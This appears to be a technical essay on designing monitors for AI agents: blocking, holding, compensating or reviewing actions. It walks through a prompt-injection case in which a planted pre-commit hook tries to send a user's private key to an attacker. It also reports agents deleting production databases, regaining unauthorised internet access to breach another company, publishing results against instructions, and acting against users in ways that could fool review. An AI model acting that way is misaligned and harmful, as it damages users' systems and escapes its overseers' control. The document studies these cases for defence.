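Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so their safe state has to be a way of flying. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft circling in a clear area and a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. Some software actions can't safely stop partway either, such as a database migration, which changes how a database stores its data. Suppose an agent is splitting each customer's name into a first name and a surname, and something halts it after 400,000 of 1,000,000 customers. The old version of the company's application can't read the converted records, and the new version can't read the rest.

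Denial is a safe default only if the operator knows what state it leaves the system in and that the system can stay in that state until someone looks at it. Denying a database migration before it starts leaves the old database in place, so it only causes a delay. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier blocks production migrations before they start by default.

Once the migration is running, the system can undo the changes or finish making them. Suppose the migration takes 60 minutes, undoing it takes as long as the work done so far, and the application is down throughout. After 50 minutes, finishing takes another 10 minutes and undoing takes 50. If the monitor is merely late, finishing is probably better. But if the monitor has detected that the migration destroys data, finishing is worse, however little remains. The program that handles the halt therefore needs an input that distinguishes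 a veto from a timeout.

The operator can avoid most of this problem by splitting the migration into steps that each leave a working system. The agent first copies the names into new columns, then switches the application to them, and finally deletes the old column. If a verdict is late during the first two steps, the system can finish the current step and stop, with the old data intact. Only the deletion cannot be undone, so it should not start without a verdict.

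Repeating an interrupted action can also do damage. If the connection fails partway through an agent's response, some of its tool calls may already have run. Claude Code keeps the completed part instead of requesting the whole response again, because a second request could run the same calls twice. If one of those calls was a payment, the customer would pay twice. A payment service can prevent this by giving each payment its own number and ignoring any request that repeats a number.

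## Can the action be held back until the monitor is sure?

A system can sometimes hold back an action's effect until the monitor reaches a verdict. For example, an email can stay in an outbox, and file edits can stay in a private copy. The commit point is then the moment the monitor releases the effect, so a veto can't come too late. The agent can do other work in the meantime, whereas an ordinary blocking monitor would make it wait.

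### What a monitor gains by holding actions

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and end it when it is about to break a rule. One of his example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor ends the program at its next attempt to send.

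Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that stay broken once a program has broken them. Many sensible rules don't work this way. For example, a market may require customers to pay for any apples they take, either before or after taking them. A customer who has taken five apples without paying may still pay. If the monitor allows the customer to take the apples, the payment may never come, but if it halts the customer, it may stop someone who would have paid.

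The apple market example comes from *Edit Automata* by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), whose monitor can suppress an action and insert it later. When a customer takes five apples, the monitor holds the action back. If the customer's next action is to pay for five apples, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single, finite run of the program. The monitor holds every action until the run so far, including the held actions, obeys the rule, and then releases everything it has held. If the run never obeys the rule again, only the actions up to the last point where it did take effect.

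This proof treats a delayed action as equivalent to one taken on time. If every permitted action has to go out before an unrestricted program takes its next step, the monitor can again enforce only safety properties, despite its extra powers. An agent looking up a flight price faces this constraint, because it can't choose a flight until it has the answer. Holding an action therefore helps only when the agent can do without the result for a while.

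### When a held action misses its own deadline

*Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) studies monitors that enforce timing rules only by delaying events. Suppose a server requires at least 5 seconds between requests, and requests arrive at seconds 4 and 5. The monitor forwards the first request immediately and holds the other until second 9.

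Sometimes the delay itself makes the action acceptable. In a vehicle example from *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), at time 1 a monitor receives a command to accelerate while the distance is still too short, and it holds the command until time 1.29.

But holding an action can also turn a correct run into an incorrect one. Another rule in the 2014 study requires a request within 5 seconds and a grant after it within the same 10-second period. If the request comes at second 3 and the grant at second 8, the program has obeyed the rule. But the monitor can't be sure that a grant will follow until second 8, and if it holds the request until then, the request is 3 seconds late. An agent that must accept an offer before it expires has the same problem if its monitor waits for later evidence.

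*Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* describes monitors that drop an event when no delay would make it acceptable, so that the program can continue. Pinisetty and Jéron add that a real monitor's limited memory restricts how many events it can hold.

The 2014 study also assumes that the monitor computes instantly and that delaying one event doesn't change what the program does next. Neither assumption holds when a language model monitors an AI agent, because the monitor may need many seconds and the agent may respond to the delay by trying something else.

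### Letting the agent work ahead

Engineers held back effects long before AI agents existed. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that holds back the effects of an agent's actions, drawing on several older ideas from computer systems.

The output commit problem arises when a program can crash and restart from a saved copy of its state. Suppose the program sends an email, crashes, and restarts from a copy made before the email. It may now act differently, but the email has already been sent. A recoverable system therefore holds its output until it has safely saved the state that produced it.

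Optimistic concurrency control lets several programs use the same database without locking every record in advance. Each program does its work and checks for conflicts just before making its changes permanent. This has less overhead than locking if conflicts are rare. Hempel and colleagues argue that the same applies to agents, because they mostly do what their users want.

In speculative execution, a computer guesses a result it doesn't have yet, continues working from that guess, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. With a held action, the guess is that the monitor will approve it.

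A short calculation shows when working ahead is worthwhile. Let *W* be the time the agent can spend on useful work while the monitor decides, *q* the chance that the monitor refuses the action, and *c* the time it takes to clean up after a refusal. If the monitor approves, the agent has saved *W*. If it refuses, the agent has saved nothing and loses *c*. Working ahead therefore saves time on average if

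*(1 − q) × W > q × c*

With the 33-second reasoning monitor from the earlier measurements and a 5% chance of refusal, working ahead saves time on average if the clean-up takes less than about 10 minutes. With a 50% chance of refusal, that limit falls to 33 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the system can discard the agent's work. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulates what happens when it can't. To save time, a system drafted an agent's tool calls in advance and ran them before verifying the drafts. In simulated streams of 400 calls, this caused 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running early only those calls whose tools declared no irreversible effects reduced the number to zero, by design. In each stream, this restriction delayed about 41 correct calls, while about 214 safe ones still ran early.

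*TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a way to run more of the drafted actions early. Each runs on a separate copy of the files, and the system publishes its result only after the main agent asks for that action and a check confirms the result is still valid.

### How KAIROS holds an agent's effects

KAIROS protects agents against prompt injections hidden in what they read. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and anything it does that affects the outside must pass through the monitor. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach the monitor in the same form, as file changes and network requests. This closes the gap left by toolkits that check only some tools.

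How KAIROS holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in order to continue:

| Effect | What KAIROS does | What the agent sees meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a project file | Makes the change in a private copy | The changed copy |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Keeps the request at the boundary | A stand-in reply |
| Fetching something the agent needs, such as a web page | Decides before sending the request | Nothing until the verdict |

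Ligatti and colleagues found that holding the action back gains nothing in the case shown in the last row. The prototype treats every fetch as one whose answer the agent needs.

KAIROS defers only the effects that its fixed rules can't decide. The operator lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive that data. KAIROS immediately refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It immediately releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a destination or a command, come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to have the data. It defers everything else. For instance, if the user's task names a web address, KAIROS immediately releases a request that sends only public data to that address, but it defers the request if the agent found the address in an email.

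A second language model then decides whether to allow each deferred effect, though a person could do this instead. The model receives the user's task, the agent's actions so far and where each value came from. It cannot override a refusal by the rules, and if it fails or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS refuses the effect.

### A planted script, from deferral to refusal

Hempel and colleagues give an example in which an agent sets up a code repository for a user, Alice, by following a guide that an attacker, Eve, has written. One step in the guide is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone records a new version of the code.

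Legitimate projects also use such hooks, for example to check code formatting. Blocking every hook from an outside guide would break many ordinary setups, but allowing them all would leave Eve's script in Alice's repository.

KAIROS defers the decision and writes the hook to the private copy, where the agent sees it and continues working. When the agent records a new version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The rules block this request, so the key never leaves the virtual machine. The second model now has clear evidence against the hook and discards it, so the hook never reaches Alice's real repository.

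If the hook had only checked formatting, the model could have released it. But waiting helps only if the evidence appears in time, and KAIROS has to decide by the end of the task. A hook written to do nothing until the following week would look just like a harmless one. The prototype may also have to decide sooner, because it can keep only one group of held effects open at a time and must settle the earlier effects before holding another.

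### What the tests measured

AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, has 97 user tasks and 629 attacks. Hempel and colleagues used it to compare KAIROS with other defences, including Progent and CaMeL, on an agent built on GPT-4.1. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls with rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program and runs it under rules about where data may go.

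| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS stops most attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completes. (The small gain over no defence could be chance, since the researchers ran each configuration once.)

In tests, a strict version of KAIROS that refuses everything it would otherwise defer completed only 42.7% of the tasks, and about as many attacks succeeded as with deferral. The fixed rules therefore provide nearly all the protection, while deferral and the second model let legitimate work through.

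The strict version removes both deferral and the second model, so the comparison can't show how much deferral alone contributes. Asking the second model about each uncertain effect immediately might have recovered much of the lost work. Deferral should help most with attacks like Eve's, in which each step looks legitimate at first, but Hempel and colleagues point out that no existing test includes such an attack. The tests also use simulated tools, so these figures cover the rules and the second model but not the virtual machine.

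In another test, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases with KAIROS and in 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still worked against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The second model then treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's.

Holding actions back adds little time or computation when there is no attack. On AgentDojo, the fixed rules released 83% of effects in runs without an attack, without calling a model. The second model refused only one of the effects it ruled on in those runs. Its calls increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and by 33.6% with them. The monitor added about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each request, so a task with 1,000 file operations and 100 requests would take about 2 seconds longer, plus the second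 model's time.

### When the agent has built on something that never happened

Holding actions back reduces task completion more when an agent has to plan as it goes. On AgentDyn, a test with open-ended tasks, KAIROS cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without attacks, the protected agent completed 51.7% of its tasks, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, while the unprotected agent completed 55.5%.

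Hempel and colleagues trace this loss to held effects that later steps depended on. Tasks that continued past a single held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. If each hold independently preserved 90%, it would take between four and five holds to reach 62%, so holds may do more damage in combination. The tasks with more held effects may also have been harder to begin with.

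After a refusal, KAIROS can discard a changed file or a held message, but the agent may still believe the message was sent, because it has already read a stand-in reply implying so. KAIROS then sends the agent a list of the withheld effects and prompts it to continue with the rest of the task. It doesn't roll back the agent's context, the text the model works from.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) instead treats the agent's context as something a system can always cut back to an earlier point. Cutting it back would remove the false belief, but the time and tokens would still be lost. It also requires access to the context, and KAIROS is meant to work with closed agents that don't provide it.

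The outside world can also change during a hold. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot after reading that it has passed validation. Promoting the snapshot becomes unsafe if it fails a later validation before the action goes through, but remains safe if someone only adds an audit note. Both events change the snapshot's version number, so a guard that rejects every changed version would block both promotions. A guard that looks up whether the snapshot is still valid would block only the unsafe one. A monitor that holds actions needs this second kind of check just before release, because the situation may have changed since its original verdict.

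### Holding everything until the task is done

A monitor can detect some harm only by considering several actions together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the summary may leak the key outside the company.

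Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole chain. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it could well stop a smaller share of unfamiliar risks.

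Discarding the held changes took a median of only 4 ms in the rollback tests. The delay to useful messages is a more serious problem. If the agent takes 20 minutes to investigate the outage and Cordon releases the Slack message only at the end, the engineers hear about the outage 20 minutes late. An operator can reduce the delay by dividing the work into shorter units, but each check then covers less of the chain.

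Holding an action also lets the monitor check what the action did instead of what the agent asked for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* that an approved database update may also create a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes an action has produced and compares them with the approved ones before making them permanent. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run finish and prevented every incorrect change they tested. It works only for changes inside a boundary it controls.

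### Undoing the action instead

An operator can also let the action take effect and reverse it if the monitor flags it. One way to reverse it is compensation, which means taking a new action that cancels the effect of the earlier one. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 for long transactions, which they split into a sequence of steps, each with its own compensating step. They called the sequence a saga.

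*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. RAC logs every tool call. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, but then can't book a car. If retrying and looking for alternatives both fail, RAC works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. It finds the action that cancels each booking from pairs such as "bookFlight" and "cancelFlight", preferably pairs supplied by the tool's developer.

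An older system, SagaLLM (2025), uses a language model to find the compensating actions and their inputs, which Perera and colleagues consider a risk because the model can make them up. They report that on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast as recovery led by a language model and used fewer tokens. But if RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A sent email cannot truly be undone, so RAC could treat the most permanent action in a task as one that needs no reversal.

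*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which groups an agent's actions into limited batches and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each batch. A separate undo agent can reverse the actions from a stack.

Compensation doesn't delay the agent, and it gives the agent real results to work with, such as a booking number. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) therefore combines it with holding. The system makes a hotel reservation immediately, because it can cancel the reservation later, but holds the confirmation email until the rest of the booking has succeeded. It also holds changes to local files and memory where it can easily apply them later.

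The comparison of the methods used 500 constructed cases in which an email should not go out, because a tool had failed, a check had rejected the task or something else had gone wrong.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Holding the email (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

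Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero after the researchers adapted them to the email tool. Holding the action back works well here, but only if someone has correctly labelled it as irreversible.

Even if every action is labeled correctly, Atomix can't guarantee that several irreversible actions will all succeed or all fail. If it releases two held emails and the mail service fails after sending one, Atomix can't recall the sent email. Mohammadi and colleagues have the system record which email went out and report the problem to the operator. Compensation can also leave some effects in place. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people may have acted on the reservation while it existed.

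Restoring a saved state usually reverses only part of what changed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' work. Some restore only the agent's progress and memory, others restore only project files, and a few restore a whole virtual machine. None reverses a payment or recalls an email. A partial restoration can also leave the restored parts inconsistent with the rest. For example, the agent's memory may record that a file has passed a security check when the restored file is an older, unchecked version.

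Many agent systems have no way to undo an action. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for building reversal into the services that agents use. For example, two people could let their agents make a deal on the condition that it is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. The monitor would then have time to investigate after the payment. Reversal can't undo physical harm, though, and people may watch their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to reverse mistakes.

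## When is review after the fact enough?

Undoing an action helps only if somebody finds out in time that it needs undoing. A monitor that reviews an agent's actions afterwards never delays the agent and can spend any amount of time on each action, but harm may be growing in the meantime.

### What late detection costs

Let *D* be the time from an action's commit point until somebody has detected the harm and stopped it. With a grace period *g* and a damage rate *r*, the loss is

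*0 if D ≤ g*

*A + r × (D − g) if D > g*

where *A* is the part of the loss that comes all at once when the grace period ends. Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* draws the same distinction between the delay before an action does harm and the rate at which the harm then grows.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is harmful, so it takes a harmful action about once every 100 days. The operator can hold every action for 2 seconds while a monitor checks it, which delays the agent by a total of 33 minutes a day, or review each action 30 minutes after it happens. Assume for now that both methods catch every harmful action.

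| Harmful action | Loss if review comes after 30 minutes | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad code that waits a day before merging | $0 | $0 |
| A leaked access key that costs $100 a minute | $3,000 | $30 |
| An immediate loss of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

If an idle agent costs 1 cent per second, as in the earlier timeout example, blocking costs $20 a day. Spending that on the code would be a waste, because nobody uses the code until the next day. For the key, blocking is slightly cheaper than the later review, though a review after 20 minutes would cost the same. For the million-dollar action, blocking is 500 times cheaper.

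The earlier rule for timeouts applies here too, with the delay as the cost. If the delay costs 2 cents per action and the chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000 per action, blocking is worthwhile when the loss under later review would exceed $2,000 (2 cents divided by 1/100,000).

Real monitors miss some harmful actions, so the later review can be the better choice. Suppose the 2-second check misses 10% of them and the review, which has more time, misses 2%. If bad code does $1,000,000 of damage once it is merged, the average loss is $1,000 a day with blocking and $200 a day with review. For the action that does its damage immediately, the average loss with blocking is still $1,000 a day, but with review it is the full $10,000, because a correct verdict 30 minutes later recovers nothing.

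The average detection time can also mislead. Suppose the grace period is 60 minutes. Staff deal with 95% of harmful actions within 30 minutes, but the other 5% happen at night and wait 10 hours. The average is at most 58.5 minutes, which is inside the grace period, but each night-time case runs 9 hours over. At $100 a minute, that costs $54,000 per night-time case, or $2,700 per harmful action on average. Similarly, with Railway's 48-hour recovery period, if an agent deletes a database at 6 pm on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone who works Monday to Friday has seen it.

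### Noticing quickly and recovering slowly

In some recent incidents, people noticed the harm almost immediately but needed a day or more to repair it. Grigorev (2026) describes one in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. At about 11 pm on 26 February 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects. Grigorev soon noticed that the site was down and found that the automatic backups were gone too. By about half past midnight, Amazon's support staff had confirmed that they had a copy he couldn't see from his own account. The restoration finished about 24 hours after the deletion.

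An instant alarm would have shortened this outage by minutes. Blocking the command would have prevented it, but only if the person or program checking the command knew what it would delete. The agent announced that it would delete everything Terraform, a program for managing servers, had created. Grigorev let it continue because he thought it would delete only some duplicates from earlier that evening. He hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced Terraform's records with an older set that included the live platform.

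*AIR* (2026) measured a similar imbalance in a system that detects and repairs agents' mistakes. Checking for mistakes took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containing and repairing the damage typically took about as long as the agent's own work. An operator who counts only the time to detection will therefore underestimate *D*.

PocketOS, whose outage lasted 30 hours, had a similar problem with its backups. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

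The data survived in both cases, but neither owner could have known that in advance. The makers of a TV series seem to have lost theirs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server wiped the finished season, and the show can't air. Telling an agent not to change anything is no substitute for a backup. A Replit agent wiped company data during a freeze on changes in July 2025, according to the newsletter *it took 9 seconds three months of data gone*.

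An operator should therefore count on a grace period only if somebody has tested the recovery. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and tests it with a simple query. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes. He keeps the most recent copy ready to start, so another deletion need not cause a 24-hour outage.

### Fast damage and slow detection

An agent can do a lot of damage before even a fast monitor stops it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The developer has since removed the post, so the evidence is thin, but the reported figures imply about 470 deletions per second. At that rate, the agent would have deleted about 940 files before a monitor halted it at 2 seconds, and more than 15,000 before the 33-second reasoning monitor from the earlier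 measurements did.

Slow damage also adds up if nobody checks for it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes OpenAI agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, in activity dating back to mid-May 2026. One unwanted edit does little harm, and holding every edit for a check might not be worth the delay. But if each edit takes a minute to find and reverse, cleaning up 15,000 takes 250 hours. A daily review would have left far fewer edits to clean up.

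OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained unauthorised internet access on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Somebody had about three days to stop them before they reached Hugging Face, but the OpenAI security alert that set off the investigation came on 19 July, eleven days after they regained access.

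OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which is well within that lead time. However, the lead time is an estimate made in hindsight, and an unfamiliar kind of incident could take longer to detect.

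Actual response times can differ from those in a policy, though. In the September incident described at the start, the agent's run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. An operator should therefore use measured times in the loss formula.

### When stopping the action doesn't stop the harm

The formula doesn't fit data leaks, because it assumes that damage ends when somebody stops the action, and leaked information can still do harm afterward. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes an agent at Meta whose bad advice left sensitive company and user data exposed to employees for about two hours. Ending the exposure kept more employees from seeing the data, but it couldn't reverse any access that had already happened.

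A case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how quickly others can use what an agent publishes. OpenAI had a long-running model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions are to open a pull request on GitHub, and the model opened a public one.

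OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record submissions cite it, and across them the record fell from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. One came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the pull request during testing by a different company.

Closing a pull request rejects the proposed change, but anyone who has read the idea can still use it. The grace period ended when the first participant read the page, and OpenAI could do little after that to reduce the loss. The agent gave away a training method, which helped other people somewhat. If it had published a password, the company could have changed the password. Publishing a customer list would have been worse because the company could not have replaced the list.

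The model worked for about an hour before it managed to publish anything. A monitor that looked only at the pull request would have had to catch it before someone read it, but one that followed the whole run would have had that hour to notice the model trying to get around its limits, and could have paused the model before it published anything.

### What a whole run shows

Some harm is visible only across several actions, like the leaked key in the earlier Slack example. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls this "safety drift" and points out that a monitor judging each action separately can't detect it.

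A reviewer who reads the finished run has all of this evidence, but *PASTABench* (2026) points out that a verdict at the end comes too late to prevent anything. The paper argues for a monitor that keeps track of earlier steps and decides after each one whether to intervene.

Such a monitor can also intervene too soon. In an example from *StepSafe* (2026), an agent collects personal data for a report it has permission to write. The monitor should let the agent open the data, since stopping it there would block legitimate work and the risk depends on what the agent does with the data later. To teach a monitor to tell harmful steps from harmless ones, the researchers gave it explanations of what was wrong with the harmful steps. Harmless steps have nothing wrong to explain, so for those they used rules drawn from the monitor's own false alarms.

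OpenAI's long-running model took several unwanted actions during internal use. In one case, each step could look acceptable by itself, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

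OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts or false alarm rate, and the agents didn't necessarily repeat their original actions in the replays. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the agent was allowed to end on its machine. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran.

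A monitor that reads whole runs processes fewer tokens if it doesn't do so before every action. Suppose a run has 200 actions, and each adds 500 tokens to the history. A monitor that rereads the full history before each action reads about 10 million tokens, while one that rereads it after every 20th action reads about 550,000. The server can avoid much of the rereading by keeping its earlier computation, but that takes up memory for as long as the run lasts. Reading less often also delays detection, since up to 19 more actions can take effect after a harmful one before the next reading.

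An operator can know that a run went wrong without knowing which step to undo. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work that traced failures in groups of agents and identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the responsible step in only 14.2%. If the operator has to undo everything since the last known good point, late detection means losing more good work.

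### How soon a change becomes detectable

Wald's test, described earlier, decides whether a single action is harmful. In a long run, the agent may behave well for thousands of steps and then start doing something harmful at an unknown step. Statisticians call the problem of detecting such a change quickest change detection.

The standard method is CUSUM, which Page published in 1954. The monitor scores every step and adds up the same logarithms as in Wald's test, but whenever the total falls below zero, it resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*:

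*total = max(0, previous total + value of this step), alarm if total ≥ h*

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the values are negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, so the total stays near zero while the agent behaves well and rises once it starts to misbehave. Without the reset, thousands of good steps would build up a large negative total, which would then take a very long time to rise back to zero.

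This example uses the same kind of scores as the one for Wald's test, and the value of each step is again its score minus 0.5. The agent turns harmful at step 4.

| Step | Score | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.1 |

A threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ steps apart on average. The average delay between the change and the alarm is then roughly

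*ln γ / I*

where *I* is the average evidence per step after the change, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). According to the survey *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better than this in the worst case when false alarms are rare. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard.

In the example, a harmful step provides 0.5 nats of evidence on average. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the threshold is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, and the delay is about 18 steps. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions spread evenly over the day, this means one false alarm every 10 days and a delay of about 26 minutes.

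By this formula, cutting false alarms from one every 10 days to one every 100 raises the delay only from 18 steps to 23. Weaker evidence raises it much more: if each harmful step supplies 0.05 nats, the delay at one false alarm every 10 days is 184 steps, or more than four hours.

Practical monitors can be much slower than the formula suggests. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how soon detectors flag that a language model has started making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens and an estimated 3.5 nats per token, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens and caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Counting each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text raises the average to 56–66 tokens.

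Itkin traced most of the gap to the score, which carried only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats. Rescaling the score made no difference. Most of the best detector's advantage over a simple one also came from scoring each token better, and a smaller part came from adding up evidence over time.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* already applies the same alarm method, CUSUM, to several signals from an agent's run. Detecting hallucinations in text may be a poor guide to how close agent monitors come to the limit. But if agent monitors were also about nine times slower than the formula, the alarm in the example would take about 160 steps instead of 18, or nearly four hours. A leaked key at $100 a minute would then cost more than $23,000 before the alarm, even if the monitor caught every leak.

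CUSUM also needs several harmful steps to detect a problem. An agent that deletes a database with one call does the damage before the total has time to rise.

### Reviewing most actions and holding a few

Review after the fact is enough if detection and repair together fit within the grace period, or exceed it by so little that blocking would be worse. The operator needs measured times for both, including on nights and weekends, and a repair method that somebody has tried.

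The review also needs a record that the agent can't alter. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs in these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR collected the incidents mainly for a report on February and March 2026, so they are weak evidence about newer models. An agent that erased its traces would also be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

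The agent must also be unable to do much more harm while the reviewer is reading. At 1,000 actions a day, an agent takes about 21 actions during a 30-minute delay. An agent that can delete hundreds of files per second needs a speed limit or a backup of everything it can reach.

Most of an agent's actions may meet these conditions, since they only read something or change files that somebody can restore. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 daily actions do not, because they send data outside the company, make payments or delete something without a tested backup. This group also includes changes to permissions, logs or the monitor itself, which may do no direct harm but can delay detection of whatever the agent does afterwards. Holding only these 20 actions for 2 seconds each delays the agent by 40 seconds a day, compared with 33 minutes if every action is held. Even the 33-second reasoning monitor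 would be practical for these actions, since it would add only 11 minutes a day. Redwood Research also suggests using blocking selectively, above all where an agent's permissions allow harm that is fast and hard to reverse.

The two methods work better together than separately, because the monitor that reads the whole run can trigger slower checks by the blocking monitor. In the CUSUM example, a total of 4.6 is only halfway to the alarm, but it means the recent steps were about 100 times as probable for a harmful run as for a harmless one. That is a good reason to give the next payment or outgoing message a slower check, though not to stop the agent. By the formula, a harmless run of 1,000 steps a day would reach this level at most about ten times a day, and each check would delay the agent by about half a minute.

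Somebody still has to list which actions to hold, and the list will have gaps. For example, an operator might well leave off opening a pull request, because it is routine for a coding agent. Later review can reveal these gaps. After each incident, *AIR* generates a new rule against similar actions, so that the mistake can be blocked next time instead of repaired afterward.
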